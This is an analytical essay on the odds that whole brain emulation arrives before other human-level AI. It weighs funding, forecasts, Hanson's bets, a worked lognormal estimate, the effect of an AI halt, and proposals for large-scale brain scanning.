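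Even then, the largest investments usually came before the sales. OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was reportedly about $28 million, and Microsoft's $10 billion investment came the following January. Investors were paying for expected sales, which ChatGPT had made easy to imagine. World Finance calls emulation "a harder sell for investors", which understates the difficulty.

Emulation research did have by-products. The Human Brain Project led to 12 new companies, and its epilepsy models may prove valuable. But the customers for these products don't need an upload. A surgeon who wants to find the source of a seizure has no reason to pay for a model of every synapse. A company that sells a chatbot can expect its customers to pay more for a smarter one, so it has a commercial reason to train the next model.

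Of the three, the second is the best explanation of why neural networks got ahead, and the third explains why their lead grew so large. Money mattered to both, but at first it was mainly general spending on computers, and later it was mainly a response to the networks' success.

### Was there ever a fork in the road?

Belkin goes further, arguing that the two technologies were never really alternatives. A sensible futurist in 2000 would have expected neither uploads nor machines that could pass for human in conversation within a lifetime. Belkin holds that emulation required "impossible precision", whereas AI grew out of data and computing power that people were accumulating anyway. Engineers then made intelligent machines by using methods much like those of 2000 on a far larger scale.

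The best reply starts from Belkin's concession that in 2000 AI seemed to need several major new ideas, while emulation had a difficult but plausible plan to copy a worm, then a fly, a fish, a mouse and finally a person. A funder could reasonably have preferred emulation then. The plan never got a proper trial. The European Union's €406 million was more than the lower estimates of the cost of imaging a whole mouse brain, but most of it went to other things. Microscopes can already record tissue in the detail required, so it is wrong to call that precision "impossible", although the microscopes are too slow and there are too few of them.

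The growth of data and computing power wasn't entirely inevitable either. If fewer people had played video games or the web had developed more slowly, AlexNet might have come years later.

However, this reply mostly shows that emulation could have been further along by now, not that it could have been ahead of neural networks. Delaying AlexNet by five or ten years would not have been nearly enough to put emulation first. In 2012 nobody had mapped the wiring of even a fly's brain, and scientists still lacked most of what they needed to know about how synapses learn. Belkin is probably right that uploads were never going to come first on anything like the budgets people considered at the time, but that leaves open whether a much larger budget would have changed the order.

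### If emulation had received AI's money

Neural networks received so little money from 2005 to 2012 that giving brain emulation the same amount would have done almost nothing for it at first. A more interesting case is emulation getting early the sort of money AI got later. Suppose, with invented figures, that governments and investors had spent $40 billion a year on emulation from 2005, ten times what the relevant research would otherwise have received.

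A well-funded brain emulation programme would have overcome the imaging obstacle first. In 2004, Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann published a way to slice and photograph brain tissue automatically, and the programme could have ordered thousands of machines to do this. It would probably have finished a mouse connectome by now. It might also have found expansion microscopy before a group at MIT published it in 2015, because chemists had known about swelling gels for decades, though someone would still have had to think of embedding brain tissue in one.

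Money would also have paid for many more recordings of living neurons, which would have led to better models of fast signalling. It would have paid to train thousands of neuroscientists, though those who started their studies in 2005 would not have been ready to lead laboratories until around 2020.

The update rules would most likely still be incomplete, although more experiments would have improved the odds of a lucky find. Researchers would also still have needed to test the method on one species after another.

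A rough calculation is possible with the funding elasticity λ. The median neuroscientist in the 2025 survey expected the first human emulation around 2125, which is 120 years after 2005. Assume that ten of those years are serial work and that money can speed up the other 110. With the medical-patent estimate of 0.44 for λ, ten times the money makes the work 10<sup>0.44</sup> ≈ 2.75 times as fast, so the emulation takes

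10 + 110/2.75 = 50 years

and arrives around 2055, at a total cost of about $2 trillion. If λ is 0.3, it arrives around 2070, and if λ is 0.72, around 2036. These dates are probably too early. Azoulay and colleagues measured the effect of much smaller increases, and the formula treats a missing idea as ordinary work that more people can finish sooner. The thousand chemists who failed to synthesise penicillin during the war are a warning against that assumption.

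A much larger increase in funding could have made the race close. With fifty times the money, or $200 billion a year, and λ at 0.72, the formula gives a date for brain emulation around 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. But this holds only if investors ignored neural networks for the whole period. The gaming chips, the photographs and backpropagation would all still have existed in 2012, and a student could still have combined them for $1,000. Companies would then have wanted to invest in AI whatever governments were spending on brains.

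Emulation would also have suffered if it had taken all of AI's money, because it relies on neural networks to trace neurons. In 2012 the Swiss group that had won the traffic-sign contest won another, for outlining neurons in electron-microscope images, and neural networks have done most of the tracing in large connectomes since. This imaginary programme could have afforded the Wellcome Trust's price for checking a mouse's wiring without the latest networks, but at the same rate a human brain would cost between $17 trillion and $50 trillion. Even with $40 billion a year, the programme would have had to spend some of its money on better neural networks.

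## How unlikely is it that uploads come first, and what could change the odds?

After *The Age of Em* came out, readers complained to Hanson that he had studied the wrong scenario, because they expected other AI to reach human level before uploads did. Hanson replied in his blog post *Idea Talkers Clump* by offering a bet. The other person would pay him $1,000 if uploads came first, and he would pay them $100 if other AI did.

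If uploads come first with probability p, Hanson can expect to win 1,000p and lose 100(1 − p). These are equal when p is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, so the offer suggests that he put the chance above 9 per cent, but not how far above. Tyler had said in 2010 that he was more than 90 per cent confident that other AI would come first. He would have needed to be more than about 91 per cent confident to profit on average from Hanson's bet, so on this evidence their estimates may have been fairly close.

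### Attention and odds

Hanson estimated that people gave other AI at least a hundred times as much attention as uploads, but he very much doubted that it was a hundred times as likely to come first. He also argued that attention should be spread more evenly than the odds, because the first people to study a scenario make the easy discoveries and later ones add less. Even if uploads were only 1 per cent as likely as other AI to come first, he wrote, they would deserve much more than 1 per cent of the thinkers.

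He later withdrew the second argument, after the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt reminded him of a simple result. If the value of studying a scenario with probability p grows with the logarithm of the effort e, a little extra effort is worth p/e. Total value is highest when p/e is the same for both scenarios, so thinkers should divide their effort in proportion to the odds. If the odds are ten to one against uploads, a hundred-to-one split would give uploads only about a tenth of the attention they should get.

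However, this depends on how quickly the returns fall. If value grows with the square root of effort, the best split of attention follows the square of the odds, so odds of ten to one justify a split of a hundred to one, which is roughly what Hanson saw. He did find sharply diminishing returns while writing his book, which is some evidence that value grows with the logarithm of effort instead. In a 2019 interview, summarised in *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, he asked for futurists to study scenarios roughly in proportion to their likelihood, with some extra weight for extreme consequences. This supports thinking about uploads, but it does little to settle whether anyone should pay to make them.

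### Hanson's other bets

Hanson accepted even odds in an earlier bet with Joshua Fox. The bet is settled when human-level machines first control more computing power than ordinary people do, counting brains as computers. Hanson wins if uploads or minds derived from them control most of the machines' share, and Fox wins otherwise. The loser pays whatever $3,000 invested in American shares at the time of the bet would have grown to.

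This is a stricter test than making one upload, because a few expensive uploads couldn't meet it. It also defines uploads fairly broadly. Hanson and Fox agreed to judge mixed designs by whether they were closer to a copy of one brain's cell connections or to the general algorithms in AI journals.

Hanson argued that rebuilding a complex system from scratch is usually a mistake when its parts have adapted to one another over a long time. People don't replace a language or legal code when they can modify the old one. Human minds are at least as intricate, and the economy has adapted to them, so he expected machines that inherited those details to have a large advantage. That may be true, but machines have since inherited some of those details without copying a brain. A language model learns a good deal of human language and law from what people have written.

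In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an interview from the time of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E, Hanson put his median date for human-level AI at about 2150 and was "pretty sure" it wouldn't arrive within thirty years. He thought uploads were a bit more likely to arrive first than human-level AI based on language models. Impressive demonstrations had persuaded him to leave physics for AI in 1983, and he said similar ones had appeared in every decade since 1950. He preferred to watch how much the world pays AI compared with human workers, which had long been very low and was rising very slowly.

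The share is still low, but it is now rising quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about three and a half times its revenue for all of 2025. Hanson also bet that OpenAI's GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, and by the autumn of 2024 forecasters on Metaculus gave him a 1 per cent chance of winning.

In 2024, Hanson still expected uploads to arrive before other cheap human-level AI, according to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*. The same page says he expects emulation within a century, which isn't especially optimistic compared with Sandberg's median estimate of 2064. Hanson differs from most forecasters mainly in thinking that other AI is a very long way off. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he is less definite about the order and says AI may come as brain emulations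 or "in more alien forms".

### What forecasters say about the order

Most forecasters put the chance far below Hanson's 9 per cent. In October 2025, the forecast from 434 people on Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) was a 1 per cent chance that emulation will be the first way to achieve human-level intelligence in a computer. A similar question, on whether mind uploading will happen before human-level AI, stood at 1 per cent at that time and 0.5 per cent in July 2026, according to Metaculus. In October 2024, forecasters on Barnett's question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* gave Hanson a 3 per cent chance of winning another of his bets that uploads would come first.

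The difference between 0.5 and 3 per cent probably doesn't mean much. The first of these questions may stay open until 2060, so forecasters have little to gain by working out whether the right answer is 1 or 2 per cent. But both figures imply that uploads are much less likely than other AI to come first.

### What they say about other AI

The dates for human-level AI vary far more, partly because the definitions do. In July 2026 the Metaculus forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system, a harder question that also requires the system to assemble a complicated model car. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave 2050 for its demanding definition, and its median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on earlier questions, gave 2047. Both dates are conditional on such AI arriving before 2100. The panel put the chance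 of that at 80 per cent, so the unconditional dates would be later.

Some specialists expect much faster progress. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months. At that rate, AI would go from completing day-long software tasks to year-long ones in about three years, although software is only one kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30 per cent, up from about 15 per cent, but warns that these guesses are unstable.

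These forecasts can change a lot in a short time. In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the host says he recorded a video on why many experts had come to expect a longer wait, but opinion was already shifting back by the time he published it.

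Forecasts about the economy are more cautious. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but economic growth of only 2.5 per cent a year. Barnett and Ege Erdil, two Epoch AI researchers, debated when AI would push American growth above 5 per cent. Barnett's median was 2035 to 2040 and Erdil's was 2055 to 2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

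Erdil's date leaves uploads less time than it might seem, because a fair comparison has to hold both technologies to the same test. If other AI counts as having arrived only when it transforms the economy, uploads must meet that standard too, and they would first have to become cheap enough for employers to want millions of them.

### A worked estimate

A simple calculation can turn dates like these into odds. The numbers are illustrative, and the method is more useful than any one result. Let T<sub>A</sub> be the years until human-level AI and T<sub>U</sub> the years until the first upload. Assume for now that they are independent, so knowing one tells you nothing about the other, and that each is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. A lognormal distribution suits waiting times because they can't be negative and are sometimes far longer than expected.

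If we take 40 years as the median wait for uploads, the median arrival date is 2066, close to Sandberg's forecast. We set the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the wait at 0.6 for uploads and 0.8 for AI. With a 10-year median for AI, there is about a two-in-three chance that AI takes between 4.5 and 22 years, and the same chance that uploads take between 22 and 73.

Uploads win if ln T<sub>U</sub> − ln T<sub>A</sub> is below zero. The difference between two independent bell curves is another bell curve, with a spread here of √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1. The chance that uploads come first is therefore

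Φ(ln(AI median / upload median)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. For a 10-year AI median this is Φ(ln(10/40)) = Φ(−1.39), or about 8 per cent.

If funding for uploads rises tenfold and the funding elasticity is 0.5, the work goes about 3.2 times as fast. If money can speed up all of the work, the median time to uploads falls from 40 years to 12.6. If half of it is serial and money can't speed that half up, the median falls only to 26.3 years.

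| AI median | At today's funding | Tenfold funding, no serial work | Tenfold funding, half serial | Ceiling if uploads need at least 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% | 18% | 5% | 4% |
| 10 years | 8% | 41% | 17% | 19% |
| 24 years | 30% | 74% | 46% | 59% |

A five-year median is close to the Metaculus date for the first general AI system, and a 24-year median matches the Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050. People whose AI forecasts differ this much should also disagree about the odds that uploads come first, even if they have read the same neuroscience. The choice of AI median changes those odds about as much as a tenfold increase in the budget does.

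The last column is for readers who think that making an upload would take at least 20 years at any price. If they are right, uploads can come first only if AI takes longer than that, so the chance of such a delay is a ceiling on uploads' chance of winning. Any larger number to the left of the ceiling is then too high. For example, with a five-year AI median, AI has only a 4 per cent chance of taking more than 20 years, so uploads can't have the 18 per cent chance shown in the first row.

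The odds also depend on the spread of each forecast. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10 per cent chance of machines outperforming people at everything by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047, which implies a spread of about 1.4 rather than 0.8. With that spread and a 10-year median for other AI, the chance that uploads come first rises from 8 to 18 per cent. Uploads are so far behind that they can come first only if other AI is unusually late, and a wider spread makes that more likely.

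### When the two dates move together

The assumption of independence is almost certainly wrong, because neuroscientists use AI to study brains. If AI improves faster, they can trace neurons and fit models sooner. This makes it harder for uploads to come first, because they need AI to be delayed, and that delay would slow them down too.

A correlation of 0.5 between the two logarithms cuts the chance from 8 per cent to about 3. The correlation could also be negative, if disappointment with AI sent its investors and engineers into brain research. At −0.5 the chance rises to 13 per cent. A positive correlation seems more likely, since AI already does most of the tracing and there is no sign that investors see uploads as an alternative to AI.

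Metaculus forecasts suggest that the link between human-level AI and emulation is strong. In October 2025 the median date for the first full emulation of a human brain was November 2073, with a range from January 2042 to 2207. The site normally shows the middle half of the forecast, so the range implies about a one-in-four chance of an emulation before 2042. Yet its forecasters gave emulation only about a 1 per cent chance of coming first. The two forecasts are consistent if nearly all early emulations come after human-level AI, and because of it.

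In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers an AI that could produce a century's technological progress in one year if it controlled its own laboratories and factories. He thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that such an AI will follow human-level AI within two years, and a 50 per cent chance that it will do so within ten. That progress might well include uploads, but they would arrive after human-level AI.

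AI could still help uploads a great deal before it reaches human level, so the odds depend partly on how much of the work it can do by then. Researchers who discussed this in 2023 ranked the tasks by difficulty. Image analysis was already much faster, and modelling a nervous system from its wiring seemed the next easiest. Then came smarter microscopes, followed by the engineering of the microscopes and the machines that prepare tissue. They ranked running the factories and repairing what broke as the hardest, and thought it would take something close to superintelligence. AI would therefore help most with the tracing and modelling, and least with the factories and equipment, until it was near or past human level.

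### A long halt to AI

Halting AI development would be the most direct way to reverse the order. In the example with medians of 10 and 40 years, a halt would have to make up a 30-year gap. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies and governments should coordinate on how fast AI advances. But the delay people were seeking that year was only a year or two.

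| Halt to AI | Chance that uploads come first |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 2 years | 10% |
| 10 years | 19% |
| 20 years | 36% |
| 30 years | 53% |

The table assumes that upload research continues at its present pace while AI makes no progress. A two-year delay may be very valuable for making AI safer, but it barely changes the odds that uploads come first.

Some people want a halt to AI development long enough to affect whether uploads come first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think humanity isn't capable enough to make powerful AI safe, and people should first improve their own minds, perhaps by uploading. On this view, people would need a halt to have time to develop uploads, which they would then need to make AI safe. People who share this view argue for training upload researchers now, so that they're ready to use a halt that might not last. The best AI from just before the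 halt could also help them, if the rules still allowed people to run it.

The main difficulty would be keeping the halt in place for so long. If it has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has only a 21 per cent chance of lasting 30 years (0.95<sup>30</sup>). With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, that chance rises to 74 per cent. Dafoe's point about competition suggests that the risk would be high, because any country that secretly continued could gain an advantage. The LessWrong writer who estimated the cost of running an upload guesses that there is only a 10 per cent chance world politics would permit a moratorium, even assuming uploads would be useful during it.

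Governments willing to halt AI might not want uploads either. Some supporters of a halt point out that a person copied into a computer, improved and run much faster than everyone else could cause a disaster by accident. A treaty strict enough to stop human-level AI for 30 years might also forbid human-level uploads.

### A technical stall

AI progress could also slow without anyone deciding to slow it. Companies may run short of chips or electricity around 2028. AI might improve less at the highest levels of skill, where it has fewer human examples to learn from. A system may not be able to replace a skilled worker until it can keep learning on the job, and notes saved in a file may be a poor substitute. Erdil expects a long wait partly because AI has been weak at acting independently, using common sense and handling routine physical tasks. These may be harder than mathematics, even though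 people find them easier.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, thinks AI development has already begun to shift from scaling back to research. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expected another age of research from 2026. If he is right, larger models will no longer be enough and developers will need new ideas.

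But AI could need new ideas without stalling for decades. Sutskever's first age of research lasted about eight years and produced most of the methods that companies then scaled up. If another search delayed AI by eight years, the chance that uploads come first would rise from 8 per cent to about 16 per cent. Evidence from 2026 also counts against an early stall. According to 80,000 Hours, AI models can now finish software tasks that take a professional a full day, and they are improving faster than researchers can measure.

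A stall in AI progress long enough to help uploads could also hurt their chances. Investors might lose interest in machine minds of every kind, as they did in neural networks in the 1970s. And if AI had stalled because it lacked something that brains do, such as learning continuously, research on uploads might show developers of brain-inspired AI how to do it before uploads were ready.

People who think AI will stall don't agree that uploads would arrive instead. On the prediction market Manifold, the question *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* stood at 38 per cent, but only a handful of people had traded on it. That is higher than the worked estimate of a 24 per cent chance that uploads arrive within 26 years. One commenter on the market, who has published papers on brain emulation, said he had become much more pessimistic about uploads arriving before human-level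 AI.

### A better scanner

A breakthrough in scanning would be easier to recognise than a missing idea about learning. In 2023 David Dalrymple, who had worked on uploading the worm and is known online as davidad, compared two ways to scan a human brain in ten years. The calculations are in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a LessWrong discussion between Dalrymple, Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI and the site's jacobjacob.

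The first way uses expansion microscopy, which would swell the brain elevenfold in each direction, turning 1.4 litres of tissue into about 1.9 cubic metres. A light-sheet microscope, which illuminates one thin layer at a time, scans about 10<sup>−14</sup> cubic metres a second. Scanning the whole brain in ten years would therefore take about 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion.

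The second way uses a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. These pass through thick tissue, which makes scanning much faster. Dalrymple assumed that engineers could speed up synchrotron imaging tenfold. He estimated that the scanning would then take about 3,000 years of machine time, or ten years on 300 beamlines (imaging stations). At about $10 million each, the beamlines would cost $3 billion.

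The X-rays would save $117 billion, but they can pick out only a few kinds of molecule, so they would mostly record shapes. Those shapes would be enough only if the shape of a synapse reveals which receptor proteins it contains and how many. Dalrymple thought researchers would have to label the proteins in samples from every part of the brain to find out. He also doubted the most hopeful version of the idea, in which a few hundred cell types, all recognisable by shape, explain everything.

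Even if the X-rays worked perfectly, they could bring the first upload only slightly closer. Scanning was the last component to be ready in only 8 per cent of Sandberg's scenarios. Later estimates for expansion microscopy with faster optics are as low as $4 billion, so the price of the scan may no longer be what delays uploads. To change which comes first, a breakthrough would have to reveal how synapses learn as well as where they are, and no scanner that destroys the brain can record that learning.

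### A crash programme

Dalrymple's scanning figures were part of a larger plan, which he called the first concrete proposal he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040 if funding were unlimited. The estimated cost in the discussion was about $500 billion over 15 years.

Dalrymple based his plan on the claim that a scan could leave out most of the cell and concentrate on membranes and synapses. He reasoned that people react to things in a fraction of a second, so individual neurons must respond faster still. Chemicals drift too slowly to carry a signal that quickly, except across the tiny gap at a synapse. All other fast signalling must be electrical, and in tissue, electrical differences exist only across membranes. The scan would still need to count dozens of kinds of protein in the membranes and synapses, and he thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that this would be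 a serious obstacle. He put the chance of trouble from glia, the brain's other main type of cell, at about 30 per cent.

To find mistakes early, the programme's researchers would practise on organoids, small clumps of human brain cells grown in a laboratory. They would record an organoid's activity, slice it up and scan it, then check whether a model built from the scan reproduced the recording. The participants in the discussion liked this, but noted that an organoid has no behaviour, so researchers could only compare patterns of activity. With a worm, they could test whether the upload remembers where the worm had found food. One participant feared "endless parameter-fiddling", in which researchers adjust a bad model until it fits the data and never find out what it lacks.

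When asked how he would spend a first $1 billion, Dalrymple listed small teams with separate jobs. One would label proteins by repeatedly washing one set of dyes out of the tissue and adding another, and a second would label them by joining several dyes into a single barcode-like molecule. Others would build an X-ray beamline for brains, grow organoids, design assembly lines for microscopes and finish the work on the worm. This is a sensible start, because most of the money would go to learning whether the rest of the plan could work.

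Making microscopes on such a scale would lower their cost, though perhaps by less than the participants hoped. If the price fell by 20 per cent with each doubling of output, the last of 600,000 microscopes would cost about 1.4 per cent as much as the first. If it fell by the 4 per cent that Lafond and colleagues found for wartime products, the last would still cost 46 per cent as much.

The field is also too small to use a lot of money at once. The LessWrong writer thinks hundreds of billions of dollars would bring uploads meaningfully closer, but expects a billion-dollar programme to have almost no useful effect within five years, because it takes that long to build laboratories and train staff. Volunteers would probably be easier to find. The scan would kill them, but one reader said they would consider volunteering if they were about to die of cancer.

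If everything went to plan and the first upload appeared exactly 15 years from now, it would come first only if AI took longer than that. The chance of this is 8 per cent with a five-year AI median, 31 per cent with a ten-year median and 72 per cent with a 24-year median. A plan with so many untested steps might easily fail or run late. If it had a one-in-five chance of meeting its deadline, and missing the deadline left the odds unchanged, $500 billion would raise the chance that uploads come first from 8 per cent to about 13 per cent, assuming a ten-year AI median.

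A more basic problem is that the programme might produce uploads that can't learn. In a comment on the discussion, Dalrymple said that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He thought they might still do useful work if people could divide hard problems into short steps. Other readers argued about a student uploaded on the way into a mathematics exam. She might do well, since she would already know the methods, but she couldn't spend the following year learning a new subject.

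Dalrymple also doubted that uploads would save the world even if they could learn, and said this doubt was partly why he no longer worked on uploading.

A crash programme for uploading would do better alongside a halt to AI development. With a 10-year AI median and half the upload work serial, tenfold funding alone gives uploads a 17 per cent chance of coming first, and a ten-year halt alone gives them 19 per cent. Together they give about 38 per cent. But governments would have to agree to halt AI development while it is making money, fund uploading although it isn't profitable, and keep to both decisions for a decade.
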